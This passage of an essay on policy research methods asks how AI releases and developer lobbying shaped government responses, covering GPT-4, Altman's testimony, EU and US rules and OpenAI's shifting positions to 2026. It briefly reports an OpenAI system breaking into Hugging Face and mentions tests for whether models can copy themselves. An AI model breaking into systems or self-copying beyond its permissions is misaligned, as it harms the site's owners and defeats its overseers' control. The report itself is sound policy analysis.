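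Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked how the release date, publicity and sales method might affect "acceleration risk", the danger that companies would race each other, lower their safety standards and develop AI faster. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the risk. It is unclear whether their advice changed the date.

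In OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman also argued for releasing gradually more powerful systems, partly because this would give policymakers time to "put regulation in place". OpenAI therefore had governments in mind when it decided to release its models in stages, but there is no evidence that it chose 14 March because of something on a legislature's calendar. The strategy matters more for the size of the shock than for its timing. If OpenAI deliberately released its models in steps that governments could absorb, their reaction to those steps may be a poor guide to how they would react to one large jump.

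GPT-4 also arrived after ChatGPT had brought OpenAI a great deal of official attention. The months before GPT-4 therefore already included engagement, so comparing them with the months after it doesn't measure Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

### Whether, when and how governments acted

The companies' involvement matters least for whether governments acted at all. Italy's regulator and the US Federal Trade Commission moved against OpenAI without its encouragement, and the EU and China were already writing rules. News of a release can also reach politicians through people other than developers, and professors would still have written about OpenAI's releases if the company had kept quiet after them. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s until after ChatGPT, and found preliminarily that academics rather than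 politicians were steering the debate.

The voluntary commitments are an exception. They could not exist without companies to sign them, so for this kind of policy Y(1,0) is zero by definition.

The companies' effect on when governments acted is harder to judge. In its white paper of March 2023, the British government called it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, but by early June it had announced a summit on AI safety. The companies met Sunak in between, and their engagement might explain the change of emphasis. The change could also easily be a delayed reaction to the releases, because governments take months to write white papers and the March text may largely reflect opinions from before ChatGPT.

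In Washington, the companies' cooperation probably produced the first result sooner, since the White House could get the companies' signatures faster than it could write an executive order. It did not speed up Congress in the same way. Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that when he testified in 2023 he had thought Congress "was going to do something". More than three years later, Congress had not passed the basic framework he expected.

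The companies' engagement matters most for how governments acted: which models the rules covered, what the rules required and whether anyone could enforce them. A simple count of policies is also least informative on these questions. For example, the White House commitments and Italy's order each count as one action, although only the order was binding.

### Comparing countries

Researchers sometimes study the effects of a worldwide release by using the places it did not reach as a comparison group. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) compares 120 countries and territories where OpenAI initially offered ChatGPT with 27 where it did not, using quarterly data on how often their programmers uploaded code. The comparison makes sense for programmers because people who can't easily use a tool benefit less from it.

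It makes much less sense for governments. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, yet China's internet regulator published draft rules well before most countries that had the product did. Officials reacted to the news about ChatGPT, which also reached countries where the product was unavailable.

Governments also copy each other, which violates the assumption that the comparison group is unaffected. According to Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers drew heavily on the White House commitments. If a researcher used Japan as a comparison country with less company lobbying, the lobbying in Washington would still have had some effect there through the G7.

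Comparing countries by how much attention the companies gave them is more promising than comparing governments that met developers with those that did not, but it has a similar weakness. OpenAI chose the stops on Altman's tour, and it had most reason to visit places where rules were likely. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), a guide to judging such studies, says that arguments from administrative quirks, delays or pilot schemes can make a comparison more credible. If a storm had kept Altman out of half the capitals on his list, researchers could learn much more by comparing those he visited with those he missed than they can from his actual itinerary.

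It may be better to study officials whom the companies had little reason to lobby. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed elected county, city and township officials, not members of Congress or state legislatures. Changes in their opinions between 2022 and 2023 should be closer to the effect of the releases alone. But local officials also read about Altman's testimony in the news, and the survey measured opinions, which are much easier to change than laws.

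### Dated drafts and process tracing

Dated drafts narrow the period in which a change could have happened. For the EU, the best baseline is the text that member states' ambassadors approved shortly before ChatGPT came out. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 added duties for makers of foundation models. Those duties are a good candidate for an effect of the releases, although the two texts come from institutions with different views.

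Dates can also rule out a company's influence, as with the Czech exemption, which came before OpenAI's white paper. Drafts of the 2026 American order on AI models narrow the date of the cut in the government's review period to a window of less than two weeks, but a researcher still has to find out who asked for the cut and why officials agreed. The method fails when governments keep their drafts secret, as the White House has done with its framework for reviewing models.

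Researchers use process tracing to look for the steps between a possible cause and its result within a single case. They work out what evidence should exist if each explanation were true, then look for it in emails, minutes, drafts and interviews. If Altman's Senate testimony influenced the executive order, some specific idea should appear in both and in the documents between them. The idea of testing whether a model can copy itself appears in the testimony, the White House commitments and the order. This makes it more likely that the testimony influenced that part of the order, though officials could have taken the idea from the safety researchers who were already testing for it.

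The method works best on specific clauses. It could show that engagement helped put self-copying into the order, but not what share of American AI policy resulted from engagement. Its results also depend on which records survive, so even a careful researcher may overestimate the importance of what companies said in public.

These methods can somewhat improve an estimate of Y(1,0) for the natural experiment as a whole, but they cannot measure it. Drafts and process tracing are better evidence of how the companies changed a particular rule than of what governments would have written without the companies' involvement.

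### Whether the combined effect is the useful one

A planner might reply that the total effect, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), is the useful figure and doesn't need to be split, because developers will also brief officials and lobby after the next big release. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know whether a pill prevents strokes may not care whether it works by lowering blood pressure.

This is a good reply if engagement follows a release as reliably as lower blood pressure follows the pill. Some form of engagement probably does follow reliably. Within weeks of Anthropic announcing its Mythos model in 2026, officials were briefing company executives. But the value 1 in Y(1,1) stands for any kind of engagement, from asking for licences to arguing against them, and OpenAI has done both.

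| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Government licences for the most powerful models | Six months after ChatGPT; Democrats ran the Senate |
| May 2025 | No heavy-handed system of prior approval | Republicans ran the Senate; the hearing was about competition with China |
| June 2026 | More government testing, but no required approval | Trump had just signed an order on voluntary reviews |
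| August 2026 | More rules in California's AI safety law | An OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national safety requirements | A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |

Tech Brew (2025) noted that another party was in power when Altman spoke against prior approval. In June 2026 he returned to Washington to argue against required approval, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He also asked Congress to give the Commerce Department more money to test models. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the distinction between testing and approval as OpenAI's entire argument. Required approval would let the government stop a dangerous model rather than only warn people about it.

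In August, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53, an AI safety law the state had passed the year before. According to Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, it wanted the law to require developers to notify an organisation promptly if their models breached its security and accessed protected systems or confidential information. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had previously lobbied against some of those bills.

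The September statement is not quite the reversal that NDTV calls it. In June, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law had already said that the world needed "more than voluntary commitments". The September statement asks for tests, independent assessments and incident reports, but not for the licences proposed in 2023. Since 2025, OpenAI has arguably been fairly consistent in opposing approval requirements, while becoming much keener on other binding rules. But a planner who had predicted its 2025 position from its 2023 one would have been wrong about approval, the most important question.

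Lehane's explanation partly supports the planner's reply. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. If so, the release of a stronger model changed what the company asked for, and engagement is part of a release's effect. But in the same weeks, the break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people, and an Anthropic researcher resigned with a widely read warning about the race between the companies. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to care about its reputation and its costs. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that preventing harm might be only part of the reason for the California request.

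On the invented strictness scale, rules scored 7 after a release without company engagement and 5 when companies argued for softer rules. If the next developer argued for stricter rules instead, the score might be 8. The total effect would then be 6, twice that of the earlier episode, although governments would be no more worried about the model itself. A planner therefore needs to estimate what the next developer will ask for. Judging by OpenAI's record, that may depend on who holds power in Washington and what has just gone wrong, as well as on how capable the model is.

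The next developer may also be a different company, or not a company. In 2023 IBM and a co-founder of Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about licensing, so the government response might have looked different if IBM or Anthropic had released ChatGPT. A state laboratory might not talk to foreign governments at all. To plan for such a release, one would need Y(1,0), the quantity we can learn least about from the events of 2023.
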